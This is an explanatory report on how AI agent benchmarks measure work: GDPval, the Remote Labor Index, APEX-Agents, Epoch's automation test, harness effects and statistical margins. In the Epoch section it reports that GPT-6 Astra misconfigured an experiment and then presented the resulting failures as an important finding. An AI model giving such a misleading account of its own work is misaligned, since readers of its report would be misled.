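4. They decide who does the grading: experts, trained evaluators or a language model.

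### GDPval: experts compare two deliverables

*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), OpenAI's benchmark, covers 44 occupations from the nine sectors that contribute most to US GDP. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote 30 tasks for each occupation, or 1,320 in total. OpenAI has published 220 of them.

*What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026) describes a task in which the agent acts as an account manager at a medical equipment manufacturer. The agent receives a customer's request and a price spreadsheet, and must look up World Health Organization standards and produce a quote as a spreadsheet. The average GDPval task takes a professional about seven hours.

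Experts then compare the agent's file with a professional's, without knowing which is which. They choose the better one or declare a tie. The usual score is the share of comparisons that the agent wins or ties.

At launch in September 2025, the best model, Claude Opus 4.1, won or tied just under half of its comparisons. By February 2026, GPT-5.2 Pro had reached 74%, with 60% wins and 14% ties. GPT-5.2 at its highest reasoning setting won 50% and tied 21%, so it trailed GPT-5.2 Pro by three points if ties count and ten if they don't. Brand and Burnham prefer to count ties, because some human deliverables leave little room for improvement.

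GDPval's scores have risen, and its tasks have also become dated. More than half require research on the live web, where some of the sources have started to disappear. About 5% of the tasks were written for a date that has passed. One is to analyze the energy market in the first half of 2025 as if those months were still to come, but an agent can now look up what happened.

Kan and colleagues found that GDPval and its derivatives were still the most popular general-purpose benchmarks in model announcements in November 2026. One derivative, GDPval-AA, comes from the testing firm Artificial Analysis. In the version that Brand and Burnham describe, a language model compares the agents' files only with each other, not with a professional's. GDPval-AA can therefore rank new models but can't show how they compare with people.

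### The Remote Labor Index: would a client accept it?

The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, and the data company Scale AI built the *Remote Labor Index* from finished freelance projects (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025). They recruited 358 experienced freelancers through the website Upwork and paid them an average of $41 for each sample of past work. They collected 550 projects from these freelancers and added some from other sources. After removing unsuitable projects, they had 240.

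The average project took the freelancer 28.9 hours and cost $633, while the medians were 11.5 hours and $200. The freelancers reported these figures themselves, though Brand and Burnham point out that the hours fit the prices fairly well.

The projects cover 23 of Upwork's 64 categories. Mazeika and colleagues excluded work that involves talking to the client, working in a team or waiting weeks for a result. They also excluded anything that evaluators couldn't inspect in a web browser, such as a website's server code. The remaining projects lean heavily towards design, video, audio and 3D modelling.

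In one project, a client wants a new version of an engagement ring, with a pointed oval stone in place of the rectangular one. The agent gets a photograph and a table of measurements, and must deliver a 3D model and realistic pictures of the ring in rose gold and yellow gold.

Three evaluators compare the agent's work with the freelancer's. An evaluator accepts the agent's work if it meets the brief at least as well as the freelancer's and a reasonable client would accept it as the commissioned work. The majority decides, and the automation rate is the share of projects accepted.

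The best agent in October 2025, a commercial product called Manus, had an automation rate of 2.5%, which amounted to six projects. Those six were worth $1,720 out of a possible $143,991, so they were cheaper than average. Many failures were basic, and a typical one was a video that ran for eight seconds when the client wanted eight minutes. Evaluators found poor quality in 45.6% of deliverables, missing parts in 35.7% and corrupted files in 17.6%.

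The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, which the newsletter Import AI (2026) covered on 6 July, reports much better results. Claude Fable 5 automated 15.8% of projects, Claude Opus 4.8 8.3% and GPT-5.5 6.3%. Fable 5's ring was far better than earlier attempts, but the claws holding the stone still looked carelessly made, and a client would not have accepted it.

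### Why the scores started so far apart

| | GDPval | Remote Labor Index |
|---|---|---|
| Source of tasks | Written by professionals | Mostly finished freelance projects |
| Typical output | Documents and spreadsheets | Designs, videos, audio, 3D models |
| Average human time | 7 hours | 29 hours |
| To succeed, the agent's work must | Beat or tie a professional's | Match a professional's and satisfy a client |
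| Best score at launch | About 48% (Claude Opus 4.1, September 2025) | 2.5% (Manus, October 2025) |
| Later best score | 74% (GPT-5.2 Pro, February 2026) | 15.8% (Claude Fable 5, by July 2026) |

Both benchmarks are meant to measure real, valuable work, but at launch agents nearly matched professionals on one and failed almost every task on the other. The kind of output required probably explains most of this gap. Language models are much better at writing a report than at building a 3D model, and they have trouble checking their own work when that requires watching a video or playing a game. The few early successes on the Remote Labor Index were mostly in audio editing, image generation, report writing and interactive charts.

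Brand and Burnham also cite the projects' greater length, but this seems a weaker explanation because the Center for AI Safety later found that success on the Remote Labor Index doesn't fall as human working time rises. Models take minutes to finish some digital art and programming work that would take a person hours, but they fail at transcribing music, which a skilled person does quickly.

The test conditions also limited agents' performance. The first agents tested on the Remote Labor Index had one hour per project and little of the relevant software. But Claude Opus 4.5 still scored only about 4% after the researchers had extended the time limit and installed more programs.

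The two benchmarks also use different grading standards. A GDPval expert can prefer the agent's file to the human's even if a customer would reject both. On the Remote Labor Index, the agent's work has to be acceptable as well as comparable to the human's. Nobody has graded the same deliverables both ways, so it's unclear how many points of the gap in scores come from this difference.

The increase from 2.5% to 15.8% came from changes to the test as well as better models. Agents in the 2026 tests had up to 24 hours per project, more than 30 professional programs, and a second agent that criticised drafts until they improved or the project's budget ran out. That budget was $50 for most models and $150 for Fable 5.

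### Newer tests with messier files

GDPval and the Remote Labor Index give the agent only the files it needs. Office workers usually have to find the right file among many others, and two newer benchmarks include this part of the job.

*APEX-Agents* (Vidgen, Mann et al., January 2026) contains 480 tasks from investment banking, management consulting and corporate law. In one legal task, the agent has to decide whether the information exposed in a data breach counts as personal data under EU law. The task's folders contain the details of the breach and the relevant law, but also another client's files and privacy laws from outside the EU.

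The tasks take experts about two hours on average, and roughly 90% require only a written answer. According to *Is Bash All You Need?* (2026), a language model checks the agent's answer and any files the agent changed against each item on the rubric. The agent passes only if it meets every item.

Gemini 3 Flash led at launch with 24.0%, and Claude Opus 4.6 had reached 30% by February. By autumn 2026, *APEX Benchmarks*, the leaderboard run by the test's creator, Mercor, listed Claude Sonnet 5.5 at 75.5% (± 4.7 points). These scores are hard to compare because the leaderboard now uses version 1.1 of the test. *AutoSwarm* (2026) describes 80 banking tasks in that version, half as many as in the original, and an easier selection of tasks could account for part of the increase.

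AA-Briefcase, which Artificial Analysis released in 2026, has much more material to search. Its 91 tasks belong to projects that would last several weeks, and the evidence is scattered across thousands of chat messages, emails, meeting transcripts and data files. The Decoder's *New benchmark exposes how badly AI struggles with real knowledge work* reports that Claude Fable 5 met the largest share of rubric items but met all of them on only 3% of tasks, or about three. On 31 tasks, no model met half of the rubric items.

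GDPx has 206 tasks across 11 domains. Its makers at the research firm SemiAnalysis think GDPval is out of date because OpenAI designed it before agents were widely used. When GDPx launched on 1 November 2026, Claude Opus 5.5 had the best score, 12%. Kan and colleagues report that by 26 November, GPT-6.2 Astra had reached 19.3% and Claude Fable 5.2 had reached 16.4%.

Kan and colleagues wanted tasks that the best models would usually fail, so that later models would have room to improve. A launch score of 12% therefore doesn't mean that AI can do 12% of the work in those fields. The professionals who wrote the APEX-Agents tasks also revised them with help from language models to make them harder. Difficult tasks make it easier to compare strong models, but they leave out the routine work that fills much of a consultant's or lawyer's week.

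Some of these companies also have a commercial interest in the results. Mercor recruits professionals to produce data for AI developers, and Scale AI also sells data to developers. SemiAnalysis sells research on the AI industry and made GDPx with 14 data suppliers. A test that leading models fail can advertise the expert data that might help them pass. OpenAI has the opposite incentive with GDPval because it tests its own models on it, although a competitor's model came first at launch.

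Outsiders can check these results only to the extent that the benchmark makers publish their tasks. All 480 original APEX-Agents tasks are public, along with their rubrics and files, but only 10 of the 240 projects in the Remote Labor Index are.

### Experts, rubrics and model graders

Expert comparison takes a lot of time because people have to open and inspect the files for each new model. Evaluators for the Remote Labor Index take an average of 11.4 minutes to decide whether to accept a deliverable. With three evaluators for each of 240 projects, testing one model takes about 137 evaluator hours.

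An evaluator can notice a fault nobody thought to list. Mazeika and colleagues tried detailed rubrics first but found that a deliverable could meet the listed requirements and still fall short of professional standards, especially in design. But evaluators may reward work for looking good, and Brand and Burnham point out that little is known about how closely their judgments match those of a paying customer.

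Mazeika and colleagues report that evaluators agreed 94.4% of the time on whether to accept a deliverable, but this is little evidence that they can recognise good work. Two people who each accepted a random 3% of deliverables would also agree about 94% of the time (0.97² + 0.03² = 0.94), because both would reject nearly everything.

In another, more informative test by the same researchers, evaluators compared work by two agents and either chose the better one or called it a tie. They agreed with each other 56.9% of the time, compared with 33% by chance, and picked opposite winners in only 5.9% of cases.

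Rubrics take a lot of expert time to write, but anyone can then reuse them with little effort. They work best for factual requirements, such as the correct value of a company, on which two graders are likely to agree. Their main bias is that they look for faults the author expected and can miss others. Artificial Analysis' *All evaluations* describes one remedy, used in its version of a benchmark from the legal AI company Harvey. The grader applies the rubric and also checks every deliverable against the source documents for invented facts.

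Language models are the cheapest graders, and they can apply a rubric or compare two files. OpenAI found that its automatic grader for GDPval agreed with experts about five percentage points less often than experts agreed with each other. However, a model grader can be much less accurate on new kinds of work.

The Center for AI Safety tested this by building an agent that opens the deliverables and decides whether a client would accept them. The researchers adjusted its strictness until it accepted about 3% of the work of four older models, as human evaluators had. They then used it to evaluate two newer models.

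| | Accepted by people | Accepted by the model grader |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 6.3% | 17.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.3% | 18.8% |

The model grader still ranked the models in nearly the right order, so a developer could use it to compare two versions of an agent. But it made the newer models look two to three times as capable as they were. In one project, GPT-5.5 had to design a bathroom and deliver a realistic picture of its 3D model. It made a good-looking picture with an image generator, but the 3D model was crude. To notice this, a grader has to open the 3D model in the right program, and operating such programs is among the things agents do worst.

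### How 65% of a rubric can be useless

Suppose the medical equipment quote from GDPval had the following invented rubric, and the agent used last year's price list.

| Requirement | Points available | Points earned |
|---|---|---|
| The layout follows the company's template | 4 | 4 |
| The customer's details are correct | 3 | 3 |
| The products and quantities are correct | 3 | 3 |
| The covering email is clear and polite | 3 | 3 |
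| Prices come from the current list | 3 | 0 |
| The discount, tax and total are correct | 2 | 0 |
| The factory can meet the delivery date | 2 | 0 |

The quote scores 13 of 20 points, or 65%, but the company can't send it because the customer might hold the company to the wrong prices. Someone has to notice the mistake, then look up every price and ask the factory for a new date, which is most of the work in preparing a quote.

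Another agent could get all the figures right and lose seven points for a messy layout and an unclear email. It would also score 65%, but an employee could fix its quote in a few minutes. To distinguish the two, the rubric's author could make correct prices a condition for passing, or give them far more weight.

### Epoch's attempt to automate its own work

Epoch AI has tested agents on its own staff's work, where the graders know what the job requires. The project grew out of Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?*, in which the researcher Anson Ho gave agents tasks from his own job. The agents failed every task in February 2026, though Ho expected this to change by the end of the decade.

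The larger test, the Epoch Automation Reports, has 11 tasks in five areas: graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on AI data centres, and research design. According to Mantell and Stewart, each of six models received about as much background as a new employee, along with its own workspace and Google account. Each model had one attempt at each task and no human help. Epoch then graded the work by the standards it applies to its employees.

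*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, October 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra scored highest, meeting 65% of rubric items on average. A score of 100% would mean that Epoch could hand the task over. If an employee had submitted any of the outputs, Hong and colleagues would have rejected it or sent it back for revision.

The leading models did best on well-defined work such as coding and data analysis, and worst when they had to use judgement. For example, GPT-6 Astra had to run a small experiment on other AI models. It set their output length limit too low, so 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then presented these failures as an important finding about the models' abilities, which might have misled a reader who saw only the final report.

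Claude Fable 5.1 failed a graphic design task more visibly. It had many examples of Epoch's style but produced a chart crowded with information, whereas an Epoch designer made a simple one. Open-weight models had trouble even with the well-defined tasks.

In November, Hong repeated the exercise with Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and four other models. None of the six met the standard for employees.

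The test is small, with 11 tasks from one research organisation and a single attempt at each. It may also be stricter than an ordinary workplace, where new employees ask questions and normally revise their first drafts after getting comments. Hong and colleagues don't report how often a new employee would meet the full standard alone on the first try, so there is no human score to compare with the 65%.

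Epoch's method of choosing tasks also hides some progress. It removed a simple chart-making task because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first try, and Epoch now partly automates that step in its daily work. If Epoch had kept the task and the leaders had scored perfectly on it, their average would have been about 68%, assuming all tasks counted equally. If Epoch keeps removing tasks that models can do, the average could stay near 65% while models take over more of the work.

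### From better scores to changed jobs

These benchmarks arguably test the part of a job that is easiest to hand over. GDPval, the Remote Labor Index and APEX-Agents all give the agent one complete set of instructions and grade one result. In most jobs, somebody first has to work out what the client wants, and that may change during the work.

Even short tasks can depend on information an agent doesn't have. Epoch AI's *Where is my ten minute AGI?* gives the example of emails, which take a person only minutes to write. An AI answering an email about a possible job would need to know whether its user wants the job and when they are free.

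An agent's failures also cost money, which can cancel out the savings from its successes. Suppose a company gives every project in the Remote Labor Index to Claude Fable 5 first and hires a freelancer whenever it fails. If the projects Fable 5 completes have the same average price as the full set, $633, the company avoids that expense in 15.8% of cases and saves an average of $100 per project. If Fable 5 used its full $150 budget on each project, the company would lose money even before paying someone to check the work. At $30 per attempt, the company would save $70 per project, minus the cost of checking.

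The Remote Labor Index has a measure called autoflation, which estimates how much cheaper the whole set of projects becomes when agents do the ones they can complete. Its formula includes the cost of successful attempts but leaves out the cost of failed attempts and of checking the work. Autoflation therefore describes the savings of a company that knows in advance which projects an agent will complete.

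The reply to the sceptics is that scores are rising fast. The best result on the Remote Labor Index grew sixfold in about eight months, and the best score on GDPx rose by more than half in under four weeks. Hong and colleagues also argue that automation comes in steps. While an agent meets 65% or even 90% of a task's requirements, a person still has to check and repair all its work. Once it reliably meets all of them, the company can hand over the task. Steady progress could therefore have little economic effect for a long time, then a large effect on many tasks at once.

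This is a good explanation of why rising scores haven't yet changed most jobs, and Epoch's charts are a small example of the final step. But we can't use it to predict when other tasks will follow, because the last few requirements may be much harder to meet than the rest. Part of the rise on the Remote Labor Index came from longer time limits and better software. Companies can buy those improvements too, so they are progress in what agents can do, though not necessarily in the models.

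An agent that passed every test would still take over tasks rather than whole jobs. In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, Mollick (2026) considers Claude Fable 5.2 almost as good as most experts at most intellectual tasks on a computer, but adds that computer use is only part of most jobs. Brand and Burnham expect office workers, like programmers using coding agents, to spend less time producing work and more time planning, delegating and checking it.

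The most useful evidence for an employer would be a list of its own tasks, showing which ones an agent can complete without corrections and how long the results take to check. Epoch has begun to collect this for its own staff. A hospital supplier could do the same with last month's quotes, including those where the customer didn't specify the number of beds.

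## Choosing the harness, tools and budget

The choice of software (the harness), tools and limits for an agent can change its score as much as a new model does. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of Claude Opus 4.5, which solved 45.9% of the tasks in SWE-Bench Pro under a standard harness and 55.4% in Claude Code, Anthropic's own coding agent. Under the standard harness, only 4.9 points separated the best and worst of six leading models.

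The budget also affects the score. If an agent needs 120 steps to process the three March invoices, it fails with a limit of 100 steps and succeeds with a limit of 150, even with the same model and harness. A score therefore measures the combination of model, harness and budget.

### Settings to fix and report

| Setting | What testers should report |
|---|---|
| Prompts | The full instructions from both the benchmark and the harness |
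| Tools | Every tool, and whether the agent can run code or search the web |
| Context handling | What stays in the model's view, and what the harness summarises or drops |
| Limits | Maximum steps, minutes and length of each response |
| Reasoning effort | The setting, and whether the score is the best of several settings |
| Spending | The cap and the amount actually spent |
| Retries | Which failures get another try |
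| Access | Model version, provider and programming interface |

A harness's prompt can conflict with a benchmark's instructions. AssistantBench, a test of web research, tells agents to return a blank answer if they can't find the information. Kapoor and colleagues used a harness that told agents to give an answer anyway and mark it as unsuccessful in a separate field. Some models then explained in the answer field why they had no answer, and lost points for it.

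Limits can affect scores even when nobody thinks of them as part of the test. *What Does a Harness Buy?* (Liu and Han, 2026) ran the model Qwen3.8-27B on 445 coding tasks in three harnesses. In Claude Code, 52 attempts hit the cap on the length of a single response, and the harness prompted the model to continue. OpenCode instead ended 34 attempts at the cap, 33 of which failed, and it scored 8 to 9 points below the other two harnesses.

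A retry rule is harmless if it only repairs technical faults. For example, ARC-AGI-3's testing software prompts the model again after a badly formatted move, according to ARC Prize's *Benchmarking Tooling (BETA)*. But if a harness reruns each failed task until the grader accepts an attempt, the reported success rate is a pass@k score.

The interface used to access a model can also affect its score. Epoch AI cites a report by the developer MiniMax that its model's score on tau-bench differed by 23 percentage points between the company's own interface and the one most testing software uses.

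### What the Holistic Agent Leaderboard found

Kapoor and colleagues built the Holistic Agent Leaderboard (HAL) to hold more of these settings constant. HAL is an evaluation harness that works with different agent harnesses. An agent needs only one standard function that accepts a task and returns a response. HAL runs many attempts in parallel on virtual machines, which cut evaluation time from weeks to hours. It also records every model call and calculates the cost.

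The team tested nine models from 2025 on nine benchmarks in web navigation, coding, science and customer service. The 21,730 attempts cost about $40,000. Earlier published results were a poor basis for comparison because only two of the nine benchmarks had results for four or more of these models with the same agent harness.

Harnesses built for a particular benchmark usually beat HAL's generalist harness. They did better in 11 of 12 comparisons on a short version of SWE-bench Verified, and in 9 of 12 on CORE-Bench Hard, where agents reproduce the results of scientific papers. Zhang and colleagues point out that GPT-5 scored 46% on the SWE-bench tasks with a specialised harness and 12% with the generalist one. But the generalist harness was cheaper in 20 of 24 comparisons.

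The best harness also depended on the model. On Online Mind2Web, a test on real websites, Claude models did better with the Browser-Use harness and OpenAI's models did better with SeeAct. A leaderboard that required either harness would therefore favour one company's models.

Kapoor and colleagues also use this benchmark to illustrate how harnesses affect cost. GPT-5 with SeeAct cost $171 and Claude Sonnet 4 with Browser-Use cost $1,577, though their scores differed by only two points. This is good evidence that agents with similar scores can differ greatly in cost, but it doesn't show how much of the difference comes from the harness, because the model changed too.

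HAL's best-known finding is that raising reasoning effort, the setting that controls how much reasoning a model does before it acts, did not improve accuracy in 21 of 36 comparisons. The paper's abstract describes higher effort as "reducing accuracy in the majority of runs", but the 21 include ties. Accuracy improved in the other 15, about as many as chance would produce if effort made no difference. The "high" setting for Claude models also allowed only 4,096 tokens of reasoning. The result is a reason to test several effort levels, but it is weak evidence that more reasoning makes agents worse.

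### How much the harness matters

Zhang and colleagues argue that on long tasks, the harness often affects performance more than the choice among similarly capable models. They reason that a model receives only the information the harness passes to it, so a better model can't make up for what the harness has dropped.

More recent studies have found smaller effects. Liu and Han ran seven models through three widely used harnesses, then repeated many runs unchanged. On 45 hard coding tasks, switching the harness changed the outcome of 13% of tasks at the median, the same as rerunning the same harness. Switching the model changed 26%. No harness was best across all models. Tests of one model on spreadsheets and data analysis gave similar results. The harness had a larger effect on cost, which varied by up to three or four times for the same model.

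*InfoOrgBench* (2026), which tests agents on organising scattered information, also found that harnesses moved the average score by less than a point in either direction, while models differed by 27.2 points. *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index* (2026) compared results across many benchmarks and found that the range of model effects was 5.2 times as wide as that of harness effects.

These results don't quite refute Zhang and colleagues, whose claim concerns models of similar strength. A 27-point range includes weak models that no harness would raise to the level of the best ones. But many of the large harness effects in the literature come from single runs on few tasks. In *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026), a change of harness lowered GPT-4o's score on tau-bench's retail tasks from 0.667 to 0.400, a difference of four tasks out of 15. Single runs differed by about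 two tasks from noise alone.

Some large differences in score also come from harnesses that don't fit the benchmark. Liu and Han cite a study in which one harness scored 19.1% with a minimal connection to the benchmark and 73.4% with a full one. Two well-built harnesses will probably score within a few points of each other with most models, so a 30-point gap is a reason to check first whether one of them lacks something the model needs.

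### Two scores for GPT-6 Astra

In September 2026, the ARC Prize Foundation, the nonprofit behind the ARC-AGI-3 games, published scores for OpenAI's new model with two different harnesses. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Astra scored 62.7% with the foundation's Standard harness and 99.9% with a Provider Adapter harness, which uses OpenAI's own memory features.

The disagreement behind these numbers began in July, when GPT-5.6 Sol scored only 7.8%. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) blames two features of the official harness:

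- After every move, the harness discarded the model's private reasoning. Sol could see its past moves and some brief notes, but not the plans behind them, so it had to work out the game again each time.
- When the history exceeded 175,000 characters, the harness dropped the oldest messages.

OpenAI instead kept the reasoning and used compaction, which summarises the model's history when it grows too long. Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model produced about a sixth as many tokens.

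According to The Decoder, ARC Prize replied that it avoids provider-specific settings to keep comparisons fair. For Astra, it tested both approaches. In the Standard harness, the model chooses which notes to carry forward. The Provider Adapter preserves the model's reasoning between requests and compacts long conversations. The table shows scores and total costs, to the nearest thousand dollars, on a set of games that ARC Prize doesn't publish.

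| Reasoning effort | Score, Standard | Score, Provider Adapter | Cost, Standard | Cost, Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,000 | $17,000 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,000 | $18,000 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $41,000 | $19,000 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,000 | $19,000 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,000 | $21,000 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $50,000 | $23,000 |

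The two headline scores come from different effort levels. With both harnesses at maximum effort, the gap is 35.9 points. Each score also comes from a single run, so the differences among the Provider Adapter scores may be mostly luck.

Reasoning effort made a large difference in one harness and almost none in the other. A model that loses its earlier reasoning presumably has to redo much of it before each move, which it can't do at low effort. The Provider Adapter was about 3.7 times as fast on the games that Astra solved in both harnesses.

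The 62.7% score shows how Astra compares with other models under one minimal interface. ARC Prize thinks a future artificial general intelligence should be able to win under those conditions. Astra scored 99.9% with the memory features its developer designed for it, which any customer can use. OpenAI's objection to the Standard harness has some merit, because its models are trained to rely on their earlier reasoning. The Standard score partly measures how well a model takes notes for itself. That ability is useful, but someone choosing a model for a product that retains the model's reasoning has little need to test it.

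### A common harness or the best one for each model

Epoch AI recommends using a standard harness to compare models, and using leading products such as Claude Code to find out what the best agents can do.

A common harness can suit some models better than others, so the ranking it produces may not hold in other harnesses. *The Harness Is the Model* (2026) tested four models on following banking rules. Qwen3.8-flash-next came first with 93.6% in a harness where a reviewer checked its work, and last with 82.1% in one where it had to search for the policy. The models' uncertainty ranges overlap, so the exact order isn't reliable. Testers with enough money can run every model in several harnesses and publish the full grid of results, as Zhang and colleagues suggest.

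Developers may tune a harness until it overfits the test, so they should tune it on separate tasks. A fair comparison also needs similar tuning effort for every model. Results from tuned harnesses compare whole products, including the engineering around each model.

It is a mistake to put scores from different harnesses in one table. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, lists 99.9% for Astra beside 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 30.2% for Claude Opus 5. A footnote discloses that Astra used OpenAI's harness, but the other two scores come from the Standard one. The Next Web repeated the comparison with Sol without this caveat, as it acknowledges in *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*. Under the Standard harness, Astra scores 62.7% against Sol's 7.8%, which is still a large improvement.

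Effort level also matters for Opus 5. ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) says the foundation had time to test it only at high effort, where Astra scored 54.8%. Opus 5 does far better with a tuned harness. Strands Agents' *Our production SDK hit 99.95% on ARC-AGI-3* reports a near-perfect score on 25 games with tools for running code and editing files. Astra therefore leads by about 25 points under the common harness, while both models come close to the maximum with tuned ones. OpenAI's table shows a 70-point lead only because it mixes scores from common and tuned harnesses.

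### Plotting score against cost

Testers can show what an agent's performance costs by plotting each system's average cost per task on the horizontal axis and its success rate on the vertical axis. Four hypothetical invoice-processing systems illustrate how to read such a plot.

| System | Cost per task | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| A | $1 | 60% |
| B | $2 | 55% |
| C | $3 | 64% |
| D | $5 | 80% |

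System A dominates system B because A costs less and succeeds more often, so A is the better choice for anyone who considers only cost and success. A, C and D form the Pareto frontier, the set of systems that no other system dominates.

Kapoor and colleagues use a stricter test, which also rules out C. A firm could send a random half of its invoices to A and the rest to D. It would pay an average of $3 per task, the same as with C, but complete 70% of the tasks instead of 64%. On the plot, C lies below the straight line from A to D.

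For every hundred tasks, D completes 20 more than A and costs $400 more, or $20 per additional success. A is cheaper overall if an employee can notice and redo a failed task for less than $20, while D is cheaper if a failure costs more than that.

Real systems can be dominated too. *Claude Debuts Another Opus* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% on ARC-AGI-3 at a cost of $25,100, while Claude Opus 5 scored 30.2% for $20,700. In HAL's tests, the most expensive model was on the frontier for only one of the nine benchmarks. Gemini 2.0 Flash was on it for seven, but a very cheap model can be on the frontier even with a low score.

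A plot in dollars can soon be out of date. For example, the price of OpenAI's o3 fell by 80% after its release. Testers should also publish token counts so that readers can recalculate the costs. They should report actual spending, not just a limit. ARC Prize states a cap of $10,000 per run, but all twelve Astra runs cost more.

### Checking whether two scores are comparable

1. Did both agents attempt the same tasks, from the same version and subset of the benchmark?
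2. Did they have the same harness, tools and context handling?
3. Did they have the same limits and reasoning effort? If one score is the best of several settings, is the other?
4. Do the scores use the same measure, grader, simulated user and number of attempts, and treat technical errors in the same way?
5. Is the gap larger than the difference between two identical runs?

A gap between two scores means little if the tasks or measures differ. If only the harness or budget differs, the gap can still help a buyer choose between two complete systems, but it doesn't show which model is better.

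The 72.6% that OpenAI reports for GPT-6 Astra on OSWorld 2.0 can't be compared directly with the 54.8% that Claude Opus 4.8 earned in June. Both scores are partial credit, but Astra's comes from the August release and covers only tasks that work without internet access.

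## Computing the score and its uncertainty

After a test, the grader has a record of which requirements each attempt met. To turn this record into a score, testers must decide how to treat unfinished work, failed set-ups and repeated attempts. They also need to estimate how much luck could have affected the score.

### Success rate and partial credit

*RSIAgent* (2026), which reports results on OSWorld 2.0, gives the usual formulas for averaging over N tasks, where s is the partial credit for one task, from 0 to 1.

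partial credit = 100 × (sum of all s) ÷ N

success rate = 100 × (number of tasks with s = 1) ÷ N

Evaluators also have to choose which tasks to count in N. One of the 82 tasks in the *RSIAgent* tests failed during set-up, and the researchers counted it as zero. On the original OSWorld, Xie and colleagues let testers leave out the eight tasks, out of 369, that depend on Google Drive. An agent that solves 280 of the other 361 scores 77.6% if it skips the eight, and between 75.9% and 78.0% if it attempts them.

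The gap between the two measures grows with task length because every extra requirement is another chance to fail. If an agent meets each requirement 95% of the time, independently of the others, its expected partial credit is 95% however long the task is, but its success rate falls from 77% on tasks with five requirements to 25% on tasks with 27, the average number in OSWorld 2.0.

In practice, an agent's failures on a task's requirements aren't independent. Claude Opus 4.8 earned 54.8% partial credit at OSWorld 2.0's launch. If that were its independent chance of meeting each of 27 requirements, it would finish about one task in 11 million. It finished 20.6% of tasks, so it must have met nearly all the requirements on some tasks and few on others. Still, as independence would predict, success fell towards zero on the longest tasks in *OSWorld 2.0* while partial credit stayed high.

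Partial credit is useful for comparing agents that rarely finish a task. The success rate is closer to what users care about, at least when repairing unfinished work takes as long as doing the task from scratch.

### The margin of error

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats a benchmark's tasks as a random sample from all the tasks its makers could have written. The standard error estimates how much the score would typically change with a different sample. For a success rate p on n independent tasks:

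standard error = √(p × (1 − p) ÷ n)

95% confidence interval = p ± 1.96 × standard error

For 20.6% on 108 tasks, the standard error is √(0.206 × 0.794 ÷ 108), or 3.9 percentage points. The margin is therefore 7.6 points either way, and the interval runs from 13.0% to 28.2%. If the makers kept drawing new sets of 108 tasks, about 95% of the intervals calculated this way would contain the agent's true success rate. (No whole number of tasks out of 108 comes to 20.6%, though 22 out of 107 does. A task may have dropped out of the average, which is a good reason to publish the counts.)

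Halving the margin requires four times as many tasks. A margin of three points around a score of 50% requires almost 1,100 tasks, more than most agent benchmarks have. Small sets are still enough to detect large effects, and Anthropic considers 20 to 50 tasks enough early in an agent's development, when each change tends to make a big difference.

The success-rate formula wrongly gives a margin of zero when an agent fails every task, as several did on the 17 longest tasks in OSWorld 2.0. It also makes the margin too wide for partial-credit scores, so testers should instead divide the standard deviation of those task scores by √n.

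The margin of error is too narrow if it treats related tasks as independent. WebArena's 812 tasks come from 241 templates, and an agent that can't handle a template may fail every task built from it. At a score of 50%, 812 independent tasks give a margin of 3.4 points. If tasks from the same template always succeeded or failed together, the margin would be at least 6.3 points. Miller recommends a clustered standard error, which accounts for how closely the results within each group of related tasks agree. On one reading test, the clustered standard error was three times the ordinary one.

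A confidence interval also leaves out errors that affect the whole test. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* reports a six-point gap in Terminal-Bench 2.0 scores between the computers with the most and the least resources. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.4* raises the OSWorld-Verified score of an older model, GPT-5.3-Codex, from 64.7% to 74.0% because a new setting preserves the full resolution of screenshots.

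### What repeated attempts can't fix

*On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) tested twelve configurations of coding agents on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified, ten times each. The best and worst runs of the same configuration differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points. Scores still varied at a temperature of zero, the setting at which a model picks its words least randomly. A two- or three-point improvement between single runs may therefore be luck.

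Averaging several attempts per task reduces this kind of luck. It does nothing about the luck of which tasks the benchmark happens to contain. Miller separates the two, with K as the number of attempts per task:

variance of the score = (variance between tasks + variance within tasks ÷ K) ÷ n

In Miller's example, the chance of success on a task ranges evenly from 0 to 100%, and the variance within tasks is twice the variance between them. With 108 such tasks, the margin of error is 9.4 points with one attempt per task and 6.7 with four, and no number of attempts would bring it below 5.4. Spreading the same 432 attempts over 432 different tasks would give a margin of 4.7 points. Adding new tasks therefore reduces the margin more than repeating old ones, although new tasks take much more work to write.

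Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, points out that testers who care only about a specific set of questions can ignore the variance between tasks. For example, a firm can ignore it when testing an agent on the same 40 reports the firm has to produce every month, but not when it wants to know how the agent would handle next year's reports.

### Comparing two agents on the same tasks

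When two agents attempt the same tasks, a hard task tends to lower both scores. Comparing them task by task removes much of this shared variation. Suppose one agent solves 22 of 108 tasks and another solves 14, a gap of 7.4 points. If they had attempted separate sets of tasks, the margin of error on this gap would be 9.9 points, too wide to establish which agent is better. In a paired comparison, the margin depends on which tasks each agent solved.

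| Both solved | Only the first solved | Only the second solved | Gap and paired margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 10 | 2 | 7.4 ± 6.1 points |
| 4 | 18 | 10 | 7.4 ± 9.5 points |

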